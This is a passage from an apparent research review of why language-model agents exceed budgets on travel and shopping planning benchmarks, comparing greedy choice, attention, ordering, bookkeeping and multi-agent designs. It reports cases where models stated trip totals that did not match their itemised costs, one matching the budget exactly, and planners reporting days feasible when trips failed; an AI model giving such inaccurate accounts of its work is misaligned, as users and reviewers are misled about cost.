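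GPT-5.2 got 54.2% of carts fully right, the best result in the published table. The accompanying text puts Gemini 3 Flash first with 60.0%, but the table lists it at 51.7%. A cart can fail without exceeding the budget, because the program compares its products with those in a single reference cart. In the example, a budget of 1,200 yuan would make both carts affordable, but the one with the cheaper jacket would still fail because its total is not the lowest. The shopping score therefore tests whether an agent can find the best cart, which is harder than staying within a limit. A cart can also fail because of one unsuitable product.

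Zhang and colleagues report that case accuracy fell for the three models they examined as tasks moved from simple matching to price ranges and then to coupons with timing rules. This decline suggests more strongly than the overall score does that the models have difficulty with the cart as a whole.

### Staying within a travel budget

*TravelEval* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measures overspending most directly. This benchmark has 1,150 requests for trips in ten Chinese cities, and it checks whether each plan's total cost is within the user's budget. All seven models tested without tools stayed within budget in fewer than 40% of plans with each of four prompting methods. GPT-4o stayed within budget in 38.26% of plans with a direct prompt, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model overall, did so in 31.10%.

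A budget for a whole trip is a global constraint, so these failures are more relevant to the question than most of those above. But a model can also exceed a budget because it doesn't know what things cost. Chen, Hu and colleagues partly blame missing tools, since the models could not retrieve detailed travel information or do exact arithmetic. If an agent assumes that a 500-yuan hotel costs 300 yuan, the mistake is in one entry, and a reviewer with the price list could find it by checking that entry.

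A planner that puts cost first can meet most of the budgets, so impossible budgets don't explain the failures. Chen, Hu and colleagues also wrote a conventional program that gives strict priority to the budget, and it stayed within budget in 92.17% of cases. Greedy search on TravelPlanner likewise showed that most budgets can be met. The strict program's plans scored lower on the traveller's experience than those of a second program, which could overspend moderately and met 62.73% of the budgets.

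Tools helped Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, stay within budget in 57.0% of plans, though the comparison is tentative because the agent used a newer Claude version and Chen, Hu and colleagues did not run it on the full set of requests. It met the budget on 65.1% of easy requests, 81.0% of medium ones and only 28.0% of hard ones. The hard requests include more preferences, and 30% of them have a deliberately tight budget. Tight budgets alone can't explain the drop, because even if the agent broke all of them, it must also have broken many of the more generous ones. More preferences leave fewer cheap combinations, which reduces the slack even when the budget stays the same.

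TravelEval is also limited evidence about 2026 because it tested older models: GPT-4o dates from 2024, and GPT-5-chat and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a much better result for a newer model on *TREK*, a benchmark with 800 requests and an artificial database of flights, hotels, attractions and rental cars in 375 cities. For each of the 533 requests that have a solution, they priced a reference plan and set the budget above its cost, with either a tight or a loose margin.

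GPT-5.6, the strongest of 15 models, fully solved 46.2% of the 533 requests. It did poorly on only one of the nine scoring dimensions, the traveller's unstated needs. On each of the others, including the budget, it succeeded in at least 86.7% of the tasks where that dimension applied. It therefore broke at most 13.3% of the budgets, and it had to find the prices itself within 15 counted tool calls.

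The requests without a solution also test whether a model can judge a plan as a whole. In 89 of them, the budget is lower than the cheapest possible trip, and the correct response is to refuse and name the budget as the reason. Another 178 are impossible because a flight connection or a named hotel, attraction or type of car doesn't exist. GPT-5.6 refused correctly in 97.0% of all 267 cases. Even if all eight errors involved budgets, it recognised at least 81 of the 89 impossible ones. This result is less impressive if the budgets are far below the minimum, because an agent can reject a budget of $200 for a week abroad without adding up the costs carefully.

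### Needs that travellers do not state

More than half of GPT-5.6's trips still failed, mostly because of its one weak dimension, which is whether the bookings include the facilities a traveller needs. Many requests in TREK describe a kind of traveller, such as a family with children or a person with a disability, without listing those needs. Qi and colleagues assigned required facilities to each of 13 types of traveller, and the scoring program checks the bookings for them. GPT-5.6 failed this dimension in 53.7% of the tasks to which it applied. The next most frequent failure, at 13.3%, was a schedule that left too little time to travel between two places on the same day.

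The requirement covers the whole trip but consists of small local checks. For each type of traveller, each city and each kind of booking, the program checks whether the best booking has a required facility, and a trip must pass every check. Suppose a trip involves one type of traveller, three cities and three kinds of booking, which makes nine checks. An agent that passed each check independently 92% of the time would pass all nine in about 47% of trips, close to GPT-5.6's actual rate of 46.3%. Apart from GPT-5.6's rate, these numbers are invented, but they show that ordinary compounding could produce such a result.

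The agent may also not know what the program checks. The search tools list the facilities of each hotel or attraction, but the user never says which ones matter, and a sensible guess can differ from the list that Qi and colleagues drew up. A low score may partly reflect a requirement that the agent did not recognise, as with TravelPlanner's minimum stay.

Weaker models failed in more varied ways. The second-best, Kimi-K2.5, solved 17.1% of the solvable requests, and the median was 6.6%. The share of tasks with an unworkable journey within a day rose from 13.3% for GPT-5.6 to 93.8% for the worst model. The share that missed a requested city ranged from 6.7% to 47.2%. Omitting a city is the more global failure, because it leaves no faulty entry in the plan and a reviewer has to compare the complete plan with the request. Qi and colleagues could not test Claude models, which were unavailable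 from their location.

### How much has changed since 2024

DeepPlanning gives older and newer models the same tasks, which allows a fair comparison over a short period. The share of trips planned fully right about tripled within a year, from 11.3% for OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) to 18.9% for GPT-5 (August) and 35.0% for GPT-5.2 (December). On carts, the three models scored 38.5%, 44.2% and 54.2%.

Better software around a model can bring similar gains. Paul and colleagues had a language model repeatedly rewrite the prompts, tools and workflow of GPT-5.4-mini without changing the model. After 4,000 trial plans, the share of fully correct trips had risen from 25.0% to 64.4%, and the share of fully correct carts from 50.8% to 66.7%. The tuning also used half of the test tasks, but the improvement carried over to the others. On 60 trips not used in the tuning, the share with any error fell from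 73.3% to 34.6%. The same method raised the composite score of Mistral Medium 3.5 from 32 to 42 but left its share of fully correct plans at 1.6%.

Across benchmarks, the clearest improvement is in staying within budget. On TravelPlanner, GPT-4-Turbo did so in at best about half of its complete plans without invented entries. GPT-5.6 did so in at least 86.7% of cases in TREK. Looser budgets may explain some of this difference, because TREK includes some with a loose margin, while TravelPlanner's are probably tight. Separating the effect of looser budgets from improvement in the models would require testing GPT-5.6 on TravelPlanner's budgets. Still, looser budgets seem unlikely to explain the whole difference, since GPT-5.6 also recognised nearly all the budgets that no trip could meet.

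Meanwhile, the tasks became harder. Wang, Yang and colleagues count about three constraints in a TravelPlanner request and more than 15 in *WorldTravel*. TravelPlanner requires a plan by the day, while DeepPlanning requires one by the minute and TREK adds needs that the user doesn't state. This explains how the best models can still fail at half or more of the trips even though they have improved a great deal. But the newer benchmarks are not harder in every way. TREK gives agents a free tool that calculates travel times exactly as the scoring program does.

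These results may already understate what the best systems can do, because none of the studies tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4. The results are consistent with GPT-5.6 breaking the budget in up to about one trip in eight.

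## Why do models that get single steps right break the limit on the whole?

Researchers have proposed four causes, but nobody has yet shown which matters most. An agent may take the best-looking option at each step and ignore what that leaves for later steps. The user's request may have less influence on the agent's choices as the plan grows. The agent may favour whichever requirement came last. Or it may get the running total wrong because it never looked up a price, misread it or added incorrectly. These causes need different remedies, since a calculator fixes addition errors but doesn't help an agent that adds correctly but makes poor choices. For current reasoning models, addition errors are probably the least important cause, but the evidence doesn't separate the effects of the other three.

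### Taking the best next step

A greedy planner takes whichever action looks best now. In the three-day trip with a $900 budget, a planner that scores each day by how pleasant it is will choose three pleasant days and spend $1,020. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models choose greedily when they reason step by step, and that this is why they fail at long tasks.

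They describe a task as a set of states and actions. In state s, each available action a leads to a known next state, T(s, a), and earns a reward, r̂. The greedy policy is:

π_greedy(s) = the action a with the highest r̂(s, a, T(s, a))

A plan's return is the sum of the rewards from all its steps. The greedy policy chooses the action with the largest immediate reward, but that action may lead to a state where only small rewards remain. For their proofs, Wang and colleagues replace the reward with a score, û(s, a), for how attractive an action looks to the agent. This score need not reflect the action's later effects.

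They then prove that greedy choice can be arbitrarily bad. Suppose that in some state, action a scores higher than action b. For any number M, there is an environment in which the greedy policy earns nothing and the best policy earns at least M. The proof uses a two-step environment. Neither a nor b earns anything immediately, but the only remaining action earns 0 after a and M after b. The greedy policy takes a because it scores higher, so it earns nothing.

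Beam search, which keeps the B highest-scoring partial plans at each step, does not help in the worst case either. If an agent can choose among B + 1 useless first actions, each with a score of 1, and one valuable action with a score of 0, the useless actions fill the beam and the search drops the valuable one before its reward appears. With a width of 8, which Wang and colleagues used in their experiments, nine useless actions are enough. A wide enough beam would keep the valuable action, but adding more useless actions would make the search fail again.

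The three-day trip shows a simpler problem with a wider search, which can't help unless the score includes the total cost. A beam of eight can hold all eight possible trips, but ranking them by pleasantness will still select the one that costs $1,020.

These proofs show what can happen, not how often it does. Looking ahead has a worst case too. Suppose a planner counts the rewards of only the next k steps in a task of H steps. An appendix to the paper proves that in some environments it falls short of the best return by at least:

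R_max × ⌊(H − 1) / (k + 1)⌋

R_max is the largest possible reward for one step, and the brackets mean rounding down. In the proof, each reward is one step beyond what the planner counts. A planner that counts three steps in a 13-step task can therefore miss three rewards of size R_max.

### Forcing the first move

Wang and colleagues studied greedy choice in models that answered questions by moving through a knowledge graph, a network of facts whose links might connect a film to its director and the director to a birthplace. They paired every question with a part of the graph that contained at least one path to the answer, so missing information could not explain a failure. They kept the model fixed, by default Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, and changed only how the agent chose its next move.

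They also marked some first moves as traps. A trap is among the highest-scoring moves, but it leads to a place from which the agent can't reach the answer or needs a much longer path. These are the results across three sets of questions:

| Method | Began with a trap | Average step of first error | Reached the answer after an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% |
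| Two-step lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% |

Wang and colleagues propose a method called FLARE, which simulates 16 possible continuations of up to three steps before each move. A language model compares the simulated paths and scores each as a whole, and FLARE credits that score to every move on the path. The agent then makes only the best next move and repeats the process. With FLARE, Llama 3.1 8B beat a greedy GPT-4o, a much stronger model, in five of six comparisons and almost matched it in the other.

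In the most direct test, Wang and colleagues forced the first move. All the methods performed equally well when they had to begin correctly, and all failed when they had to begin with a trap. The first move therefore accounts for much of the difference between the methods on these questions. The trap result is less informative because Wang and colleagues defined a trap as a move that makes the answer unreachable or much further away.

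The experiment is only loosely like a plan that goes over budget. A trap is a wrong step, and a reviewer with a map of the graph could reject it without seeing the rest of the path. The trip with three pleasant days contains no such step. Greedy choices also lead to overspending only when the agent optimizes for something other than low cost. The greedy search in TravelPlanner optimized for low prices, and it did better than GPT-4-Turbo on the hard constraints.

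### Whether a reasoning model is greedy

Wang and colleagues treat step-by-step reasoning in general as greedy. Their definition fits a model that names a hotel straight away, but it fits less well if the model first drafts three complete itineraries and adds up the cost of each, because its choice of hotel then depends on the cost of the whole trip.

The proofs don't cover that kind of reasoning either. Each proof fixes the scores first, then builds an environment in which the highest-scoring action turns out badly. But a model that reads the prices and works out the totals would give different scores if the prices changed. So nobody can fix its scores in advance and then choose prices that make its highest-scoring action a bad one, unless the model makes a mistake or stops looking too early.

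One of the paper's own results also suggests that reasoning can replace some explicit lookahead. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, an agent that had learned to think before acting through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) succeeded in 77.4% of tasks, compared with 77.8% for an agent with FLARE. On 200 tasks, the difference is less than one task. However, the two agents may differ in more than their planning. Wang and colleagues think the trained agent partly looks ahead, so they do not regard it as purely greedy.

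*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) suggests why writing matters so much. The study used probes to predict, from a model's internal state, what it would write later. On tasks that need several explicit steps, the probes were at first little better than chance at predicting the final answer, and they became reliable only near the end of the reasoning. If models have no detailed plan before they start writing, they have to look ahead mostly in the text itself, so a model that must answer at once has little opportunity to compare whole trips.

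This fits the large gains from reasoning that Zhang and colleagues measured in DeepPlanning. But written reasoning also gives a model room to reread the request and add up prices, so the gains also fit any explanation in which the model needed more working space. The greedy account is most convincing for models that answer directly. For reasoning models, it depends on how many alternatives they compare before they stop.

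### Losing sight of the request

An agent might also overspend because the budget has little effect on what it writes. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing the Barriers of Language Agents in Planning*, tried to measure this. They blanked out part of the prompt and calculated how much less likely the model became to write each piece of its plan. The difference is the attribution score:

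S(i, j) = P(y_j | X, Y_1…j−1) − P(y_j | X̂_i, Y_1…j−1)

Here X is the full prompt, X̂_i is the prompt without part i, y_j is one piece of the plan, and Y_1…j−1 is everything in the plan before it. As an invented example, suppose a model picks a certain hotel with a probability of 60% when the prompt includes the price and 45% when it doesn't. The price then has a score of 0.15. Xie and colleagues rescaled the real scores so that 100 means one part of the prompt dominates the choice.

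Constraints scored under 25 for every model Xie and colleagues measured, both on TravelPlanner and on BlocksWorld, a puzzle in which a model plans how to restack blocks. The score for the user's request fell as the plan went on, and models also did worse on longer plans. Xie and colleagues concluded that agents lose track of the goal. At the time, even o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, solved 15.6% of the TravelPlanner tasks. But OpenAI's interface did not give enough access to calculate scores for o1 or the GPT models, so the study doesn't show whether o1 failed for this reason.

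On TravelPlanner, the "constraint" that Xie and colleagues blanked out was the attributes of the items the agent had chosen, such as their prices, rather than the budget. A low score therefore means that seeing the price hardly changed the choice of hotel. An agent that ignores prices will often overspend, so this could well be a cause of broken budgets. But price should also have little influence when the budget leaves plenty of room.

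Constraints can matter a lot for success even when the constraint score is low. When Xie and colleagues removed the constraint descriptions from BlocksWorld, Llama 3.1 70B's success rate fell from 38.8% to 9.8%, even though its constraint score was below 25. They warn that the absolute score does not directly determine performance.

The request's measured influence can also fall without any loss of focus. The formula compares the probability of a choice with and without the request, and both probabilities take the earlier part of the plan into account. Suppose the agent books a flat for the first of three nights. On the second night, it will very probably name the same flat whether or not it can see the request, so the request scores close to zero. A perfect planner's scores would fall too, because each choice narrows the later ones and the plan already contains much of what the user asked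 for. Some of the fall may still be a real loss of focus, but we can't tell how much from the score alone.

A better test is to strengthen the request and see whether the plans improve. Xie and colleagues added a written summary of the rules to the prompt, which raised the final pass rate of four models on TravelPlanner by an average of 2.2 percentage points. For GPT-4o, the share of plans that met all the commonsense constraints rose from 31.1% to 41.7%, but the share that met all the hard constraints, including the budget, fell from 31.1% to 27.2%, a difference of about seven plans. Both shares rose for Llama 3.1 70B. The summary clearly helped with some rules, but the evidence that it helps with budgets is mixed.

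The pattern was similar after training. When Xie and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 45 example trips, its final pass rate rose from 7.8% to 25.0%. The trained model met all the commonsense constraints in 68.9% of plans, but all the hard constraints in only 39.4%. A model can learn commonsense rules from examples because they are the same for every trip, but the budget changes with every request, so the model has to work out each time which combinations fit.

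### Newer tests of long contexts

Later studies confirm that models sometimes follow instructions less reliably in a long context. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) found that models followed some formatting rules less often as conversations grew but kept following others. One model was almost unaffected, and repeating the rules restored compliance.

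The number and position of the rules also matter. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), nearly all the models tested complied distinctly less often when a prompt contained more than 15 constraints. Claude and Gemini models followed constraints near the end of a list more reliably than earlier ones. A typical TravelPlanner request states only a handful of requirements, so the number of rules is unlikely to explain why plans exceed the budget there, but it may matter in *WorldTravel*, which has more constraints.

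The newest models still do worse on longer tasks. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), a test of code for simulated 3D worlds, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower as the number of stages rose. The drop could equally come from errors compounding or from the original request having less influence on later stages.

There is also good evidence that an agent can remember a limit and still break it. In *SAFEHARNESS*, Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra as agents that control a robot arm by writing code. In each task, the agents were told to move an object without touching an obstacle. They identified the obstacle correctly and restated the rule, then often hit the obstacle anyway. With GPT-6 Astra and the ordinary tools, the robot avoided a collision in only about 34% of runs.

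Xu and colleagues then had the agent propose a route, which separate software checked against the obstacle before the arm moved. They also added a rule for approaching the object from the side away from the obstacle. With both changes, collision avoidance rose to 91.9%. The changes kept the obstacle's position outside the conversation, which may have helped with memory, but they also gave the agent better geometry and a chance to replan. Avoiding an obstacle is not an aggregate limit, but the result resembles the behaviour of the TravelPlanner agents that stated the need to minimise costs and then chose expensive items. Reminding such an agent of the budget may not stop it from overspending.

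### Adding the budget before or after other requirements

People often mention their requirements one at a time. Flex-TravelPlanner, by Oh and colleagues, tests whether the order affects the result. It uses 120 TravelPlanner requests, each with a budget and one to three local requirements, such as a type of room. In one version, the model received everything at once. In others, one requirement came in a second message, or two came separately in a second and third, and the model revised its plan after each message. Every version ended with the same requirements, so a perfect planner would have done equally well on all.

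The table shows the percentage of final plans within budget:

| Order of requirements | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 52 | 44 |
| Two messages, budget last | 63 | 67 |
| Two messages, local requirement last | 47 | 45 |
| Three messages, local requirement and then budget | 62 | 56 |
| Three messages, budget and then local requirement | 54 | 52 |

The paper's text gives Llama's lower figure for two messages as 52%, but its table gives 45%, and 52% is the figure for three messages.

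Both models kept to the budget more often when it came last. With two messages, the gaps were 16 and 22 percentage points, which are unlikely to be due to chance. With three messages, the gaps were 8 and 4 points, or about ten and five plans, and could be due to chance. The order made almost no difference to how often the models met the local requirements. Across all the versions with several messages, GPT-4o met 62 to 65% of them and Llama 61 to 63%.

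The models may give more weight to the latest message. They may also exceed the budget without forgetting or neglecting it, if they change only the part of the plan that the user mentions. Suppose a trip costs $880 and the budget is $900. The user then asks for a hotel that accepts a dog, and the cheapest one costs $30 more. If the agent changes only the hotel, it satisfies the new request but brings the total to $910. To stay within budget, it would also have to save $10 on something the user did not mention. When the user gives the budget last, they are directly asking the agent to reconsider the cost of the whole trip.

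Oh and colleagues found that adding a local requirement pushed more plans over budget than it brought within budget, which both explanations predict. A simple test to distinguish them would be to end the last message with "and check that the trip is still within budget". If the models had only been patching the plan without recalculating the total cost, this should remove most of the gap.

In a separate test with 134 requests, the second message stated a preference that the traveller could not afford, such as eating at highly rated restaurants "if possible". The correct response was to give up the preference, but Oh and colleagues report that GPT-4o broke the budget to accommodate it in 59% of cases and Llama in 61.9%. The new preference probably doesn't explain all of this overspending, because GPT-4o also broke 48% of budgets when it received all its requirements at once, and Llama broke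 56%. The requests were different, though, so the rates aren't strictly comparable.

Research on other kinds of instruction gives no general rule about the order in which to state constraints. *Order Matters* (2025) reports that models do best when a prompt lists the most difficult constraints first, which seems to favour stating the budget early. But that study varied the order within a single prompt, whereas Oh and colleagues had the models revise a complete plan between messages. Order can make the problem better or worse but does not fully explain it, because models also break budgets when they receive every requirement at once.

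### Missing, misread and badly added costs

The most ordinary explanation is that the agent doesn't know what the trip costs, perhaps because it never looked. DeepPlanning (Zhang et al.) reports that agents were more likely to skip searches for travel times and distances as the number of required attractions grew. An agent that also skips price searches has to guess the prices.

A model may also misread a price it looked up. *LongRCA Bench* (2026), a benchmark for finding the original error in a long agent run, describes a TravelPlanner trip from Plattsburgh to Fort Lauderdale with a $1,200 budget, which several agents planned over 223 steps. At step 73, the accommodation agent misread a price, apparently taking a nightly rate of $317 as the total for both nights.

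None of the agents caught the wrong accommodation price. One approved the budget and later rechecked the accommodation using the same wrong price. Another corrected an addition error in the allowance for food and activities, from $357 to $257, but left the accommodation at $317. That single wrong entry broke the budget, because at the right price the items already booked came to $1,230 before any food or local transport.

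Some stated totals do not appear to come from addition. In TravelEval, Chen and colleagues describe a Gemini model's plan for a trip with a budget of 3,000 yuan. The plan gave its total cost as 2,930 yuan, but its items came to 5,420, and the flights alone cost 4,000. In another case, GPT-4o left out three days of a seven-day trip and gave a total of exactly 4,200 yuan, which was the budget. Although these models had no calculator, their totals may depend more on which number looked right at the end of an affordable plan than on how well the models can add.

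*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, by Sinha, Arun and colleagues, describes a controlled experiment that shows how bookkeeping fails when there is nothing to plan. The experiment gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. Each message named a word, and the model had to look up its value and add it to a running total. This is much like recording the price of each booking when someone else has already chosen the bookings.

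Without written reasoning, models did surprisingly poorly on this task. Qwen3-32B, the best model tested in this part of the study, was almost perfect on the first step, but by the 15th, fewer than half of its runs were still free of errors. Its accuracy on single steps also fell over time. Sinha and colleagues counted a step as correct if the model added the right value to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so the fall was not simply due to earlier errors in the total.

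To find out why, the researchers rewrote the conversation. With all the earlier answers corrected, the largest models were still almost perfectly accurate after 100 steps, so the length of the conversation alone did little harm. When the researchers inserted wrong answers, even these models made more mistakes. The models seem to have continued the pattern of errors in front of them. Reasoning removed this effect in the Qwen3 models. In models without reasoning, keeping only the most recent messages also removed it, which works here because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier steps.

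Reasoning also let models do many more additions in one go. GPT-5 reached 2,176 additions with at least 80% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not manage more than six. A seven-day trip has perhaps 30 prices, so a reasoning model that has the correct prices is unlikely to break a budget because it added them up wrong.

To plan a real trip, the agent must also decide which prices belong in the total and multiply them by the right number of people, nights and rooms. Sinha and colleagues note that success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. Asking a model to check its work doesn't fully solve the problem, since some of the Qwen3 models made new arithmetic errors while recalculating.

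### An experiment that would separate the causes

The four explanations make different predictions about what kind of help would work. A researcher could give agents the same trips, with the same slack, and change one thing at a time:

| Change | Cause it would remove |
|---|---|
| After each choice, show the exact amount spent and the amount left | Bad bookkeeping |
| Before each choice, repeat the user's request | Fading influence |
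| Move the budget to the start or end of the conversation | Order |
| Beside each option, show the cheapest total that would still be possible | Greedy choice |

After two pleasant days at $340 each on the three-day trip, the agent has spent $680 of its $900. An exact running total shows $220 left and no overspend, but the cheapest third day costs $260, so the agent can't stay within the limit unless it changes an earlier day. The cheapest possible total shows this problem one choice earlier. When the agent considers a second pleasant day, the total beside that option is $340 + $340 + $260 = $940, which is already over the $900 limit.

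If giving agents exact running totals prevented most overspending, poor bookkeeping would be the main cause. If they stopped overspending only when they also saw the lowest possible total for the whole plan, the main problem would be a failure to look ahead. If they overspent even then, they would not be using the budget to make their choices, regardless of what they could remember or calculate. Repeating the request to stay within budget would then show whether a reminder is enough.

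The comparison needs controls. Repeating the request also makes it the latest text in the conversation, so some agents should receive an irrelevant reminder of the same length. The cheapest possible total already includes what the agent has spent, so the researcher should compare agents that see it with agents that see a running total, not with agents that see no figures. The researcher should count only trips with real, complete bookings, and run the experiment once with reasoning switched on and once with it off.

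Nobody appears to have run this experiment, but several studies cover part of it. Wang and colleagues changed how far an agent looks ahead, but used questions without a budget. Sinha and colleagues isolated bookkeeping, but their task involved no choices. Oh and colleagues changed the order, but did not explain the rest.

*HiMAP-Travel* comes closest to separating the causes, by sorting 68 plans that went over budget after the fact. In 42 of them, the agent spent too much in the first two days, and in the other 26, small errors in tracking the budget built up. The 26 are clearly bookkeeping failures. The 42 are harder to assign, because the agent could have overspent early by choosing greedily, ignoring prices or misreading one hotel bill.

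## What happens when planning is divided among several agents?

When several agents each plan part of a trip, the whole plan fails more often if they can't keep track of what the others have booked. The final pass rates of two systems from 2026 fell by about 10 and 16 percentage points when researchers removed the mechanism that connected the agents. It is less clear whether dividing the work helps, because neither study reports a score for a single planner with the same safeguards.

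Dividing the planning among several agents could save time, because they work in parallel. Each agent also reads less text, which should help if the budget has less effect on the plan as the context grows. But division can also hide each agent's spending from the others. On the three-day trip with a $900 budget, a single planner that has booked two days has both prices in its context when it chooses the third. Three separate planners could each book a pleasant day, for a total of $1,020, without any of them having the other two prices.

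### One planner for each day

*HiMAP-Travel*, from March 2026, describes a system in which a small open model, Qwen3-8B, plays every role. Its developers first trained the model by reinforcement learning on TravelPlanner's 45 training requests. The system then plans a trip as follows:

1. A coordinator reads the request and chooses the cities. It gives each day a city, a role such as departure or return, and a budget hint. The hints add up to no more than the total budget, but they are only guidance.
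2. A separate planner handles each day, with up to three planners working at once. Each one searches for its own transport, room and meals, and doesn't see the other planners' searches or reasoning.
3. When a planner finishes its day, it submits its bookings to a shared record. The record holds the money spent so far, the restaurants and attractions already used, and the form of transport between cities.
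4. The record accepts the bookings only if the trip stays within budget, repeats no restaurant or attraction and keeps to one form of transport. Otherwise it returns an error, and the planner has to choose again.
5. A planner that can't complete its day reports its share as infeasible, along with the type of problem and any shortfall in money. The system then stops the other planners and clears the record, and the coordinator revises the trip. The paper calls this exchange bargaining and allows up to three rounds.

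A lock on the record lets only one planner write to it at a time. Suppose $300 is left and two planners each want a $200 room. Without the lock, both could check the balance, see enough money and book, spending $400 in total. With the lock, the second planner sees that only $100 is left.

The record can stop an overspend, but it can't ensure that the planners finish planning the trip. If the first two planners book pleasant days, the third can't afford even a plain one, and the record will reject everything the third planner proposes. The trip then stays within budget but has no third day. The paper acknowledges this limit and relies on bargaining to resolve such cases.

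When a planner reports a problem, the coordinator changes the trip itself. It doesn't move money between days, because all the planners draw on the same total. In one example, eight people with a budget of $6,500 needed rooms that allow children under 10. The planner for the second day stopped after ten errors and reported a lack of availability, with a shortfall of $0. The coordinator replaced Baltimore with Salisbury, a cheaper city in the same state, and the planners completed the trip. Of 71 such revisions, 47 changed the city.

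It is hard to tell how much the budget hints contribute. In a printed example of a three-day trip to Rockford, the planners get the total budget of $1,700, the amount left and strong advice to save money, but no figure for their own day. The first planner buys a flight for $474, takes the cheapest suitable room at $210 and skips every meal, which leaves $1,016 for the other two days. This resembles the greedy search in TravelPlanner, so some of the system's success with budgets may come from the instructions to save money rather than from the way it divides the work.

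### Comparison with a sequential planner

HiMAP-Travel passed 52.65% of TravelPlanner's 1,000 test requests in the two-stage mode, where agents have to find the information themselves. Its developers also tested DeepTravel, in which one agent plans the days in order, using the same model, training requests, training method and search tools. DeepTravel passed 43.98%.

The sequential planner's scores varied widely between training runs, from 32.5% to 50.4% over four runs, while those of HiMAP-Travel had a standard deviation of only 0.48 points. The sequential planner's best run was still about two points below HiMAP-Travel's average. With a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, the gap between the averages was wider, with HiMAP-Travel at 49.80% and the sequential planner at 34.92%.

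This comparison rules out a better model or better search tools as the explanation. But the divided system also had a coordinator, a record that blocks bad bookings and a way to start again, so the comparison doesn't show that division caused the difference.

### Removing the shared record, the coordinator and the bargaining

*HiMAP-Travel* also reports what happened when its developers took out one component at a time. These are the results, in percent, for Qwen3-8B on the 180 validation requests:

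| Version | Final pass rate | Plans over budget |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 52.8 | 4.1 |
| No bargaining | 48.9 | 15.2 |
| No shared record | 43.2 | 12.5 |
| No coordinator | 39.8 | 28.4 |

An appendix gives slightly lower pass rates for the last two versions, 41.2% and 38.5%.

Without the shared record, the most common new failure was repetition. The share of plans that repeated a restaurant rose from 7.7% to 34.1%, and the share that repeated an attraction rose from 9.9% to 28.7%. Overspending also rose, but by less. Planners that run the same model on the same list tend to pick the same restaurant, and 82% of the duplicates were places rated 4.5 stars or higher.

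Removing the coordinator while keeping the shared record hurt results even more, which makes the coordinator the most valuable component. It sees the whole request before the work is divided, and it chooses the cities, which determines much of the cost before any day planner starts. When the budget was under $600 a day, the version without a coordinator chose New York, San Francisco or Los Angeles in 41.2% of cases, compared with 8.3% for the full system. Early overspending also left later days short of money in 23.4% of its trips, compared with 2.1% for the full system.

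Removing bargaining caused a smaller loss, about seven of the 180 plans. Most of that loss seems to have come from the hard requests, where the pass rate fell from 36.8% to 22.4%, presumably because the coordinator's first division of the trip is more often unworkable there.

The record is designed to reject every purchase over the limit, so overspending should be impossible, yet 28.4% of plans went over budget with the record still running. The record may calculate costs differently from TravelPlanner's scoring program, but the paper does not explain the discrepancy. It also gives two different rates for how often the full system met the budget, 71.2% in one table and 95.2% in another. The pass rates for hard, medium and easy requests average 60%, not the reported 52.8%. These inconsistencies make the exact size of the results less trustworthy than their direction.

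In 176 of the 180 trips, every day planner reported a feasible day after up to three rounds of bargaining, but only about 95 trips passed the final evaluation. The planners' reports on their own days were therefore weak evidence that the whole trip was valid. Global constraints do not account for the whole gap, because some trips failed on a single booking, such as the wrong type of room.

### The evidence for constraint drift

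The case for separate planners in *HiMAP-Travel* rests on "constraint drift", the idea that a sequential planner pays less attention to the budget as search results and reasoning pile up in its context. The paper first presents this as a conjecture, then offers these figures for five-day trips:

| Within budget | Day 1 | Day 3 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential planner | 98% | 76% | 42% |
| HiMAP-Travel | 99% | 95% | 91% |

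Even a planner with steady attention could produce a steep decline like this. Suppose a five-day trip has a budget of $1,000 and the planner spends $220 every day. The trip is within budget through day four, at $880, and over budget on day five, at $1,100. The planner made the same mistake every day, but the total didn't exceed the budget until the last day. The paper does not define its daily measure. If the measure compares spending so far with the total budget, the share of trips within budget can only fall or stay level as the days pass.

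The size of the decline also conflicts with other figures in the paper. Five-day trips make up 35.1% of the test set, so if 58% of them ended over budget, they alone would put about 20% of the whole set over budget. But the sequential planner's overall rate of over-budget trips is 12.5% in one table and between 2.8% and 7.1%, depending on difficulty, in another.

The timing of the failures also fits poorly with the drift account. Drift should mostly cause trouble late in the trip, but most of the sampled budget failures described earlier came from overspending in the first two days, when the context is still short.

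Long contexts may still have hurt the sequential planner, perhaps for the simpler reason that they didn't fit in its context window. The developers trained the models with a window of 8,192 tokens (short pieces of text), and the sequential planner used about 12,300 on a seven-day trip. If all of those had to fit in the window, some would have been cut off. HiMAP-Travel used more tokens in total, about 14,200, but divided them among a coordinator and seven planners, an average of fewer than 1,800 each.

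A small model may also handle long conversations less well than the largest models did in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. To test directly for drift, researchers could delete old search results from the sequential planner's context, keep its bookings and their prices, and change nothing else. If the planner then stayed within budget more often, that would show that the old search results had been causing it to overspend.

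### Dividing by day or by type of booking

Instead of one agent per day, a system can have one agent for hotels, another for transport and so on. This changes which constraints a single agent can handle:

| Constraint | One agent per day | One agent per type of booking |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | involves several agents | involves several agents |
| No repeated restaurant | involves several agents | restaurant agent alone |
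| Minimum stay | involves several agents | hotel agent alone |
| No clashing transport | involves several agents | transport agent alone |
| Time between two activities on one day | that day's agent alone | involves several agents |

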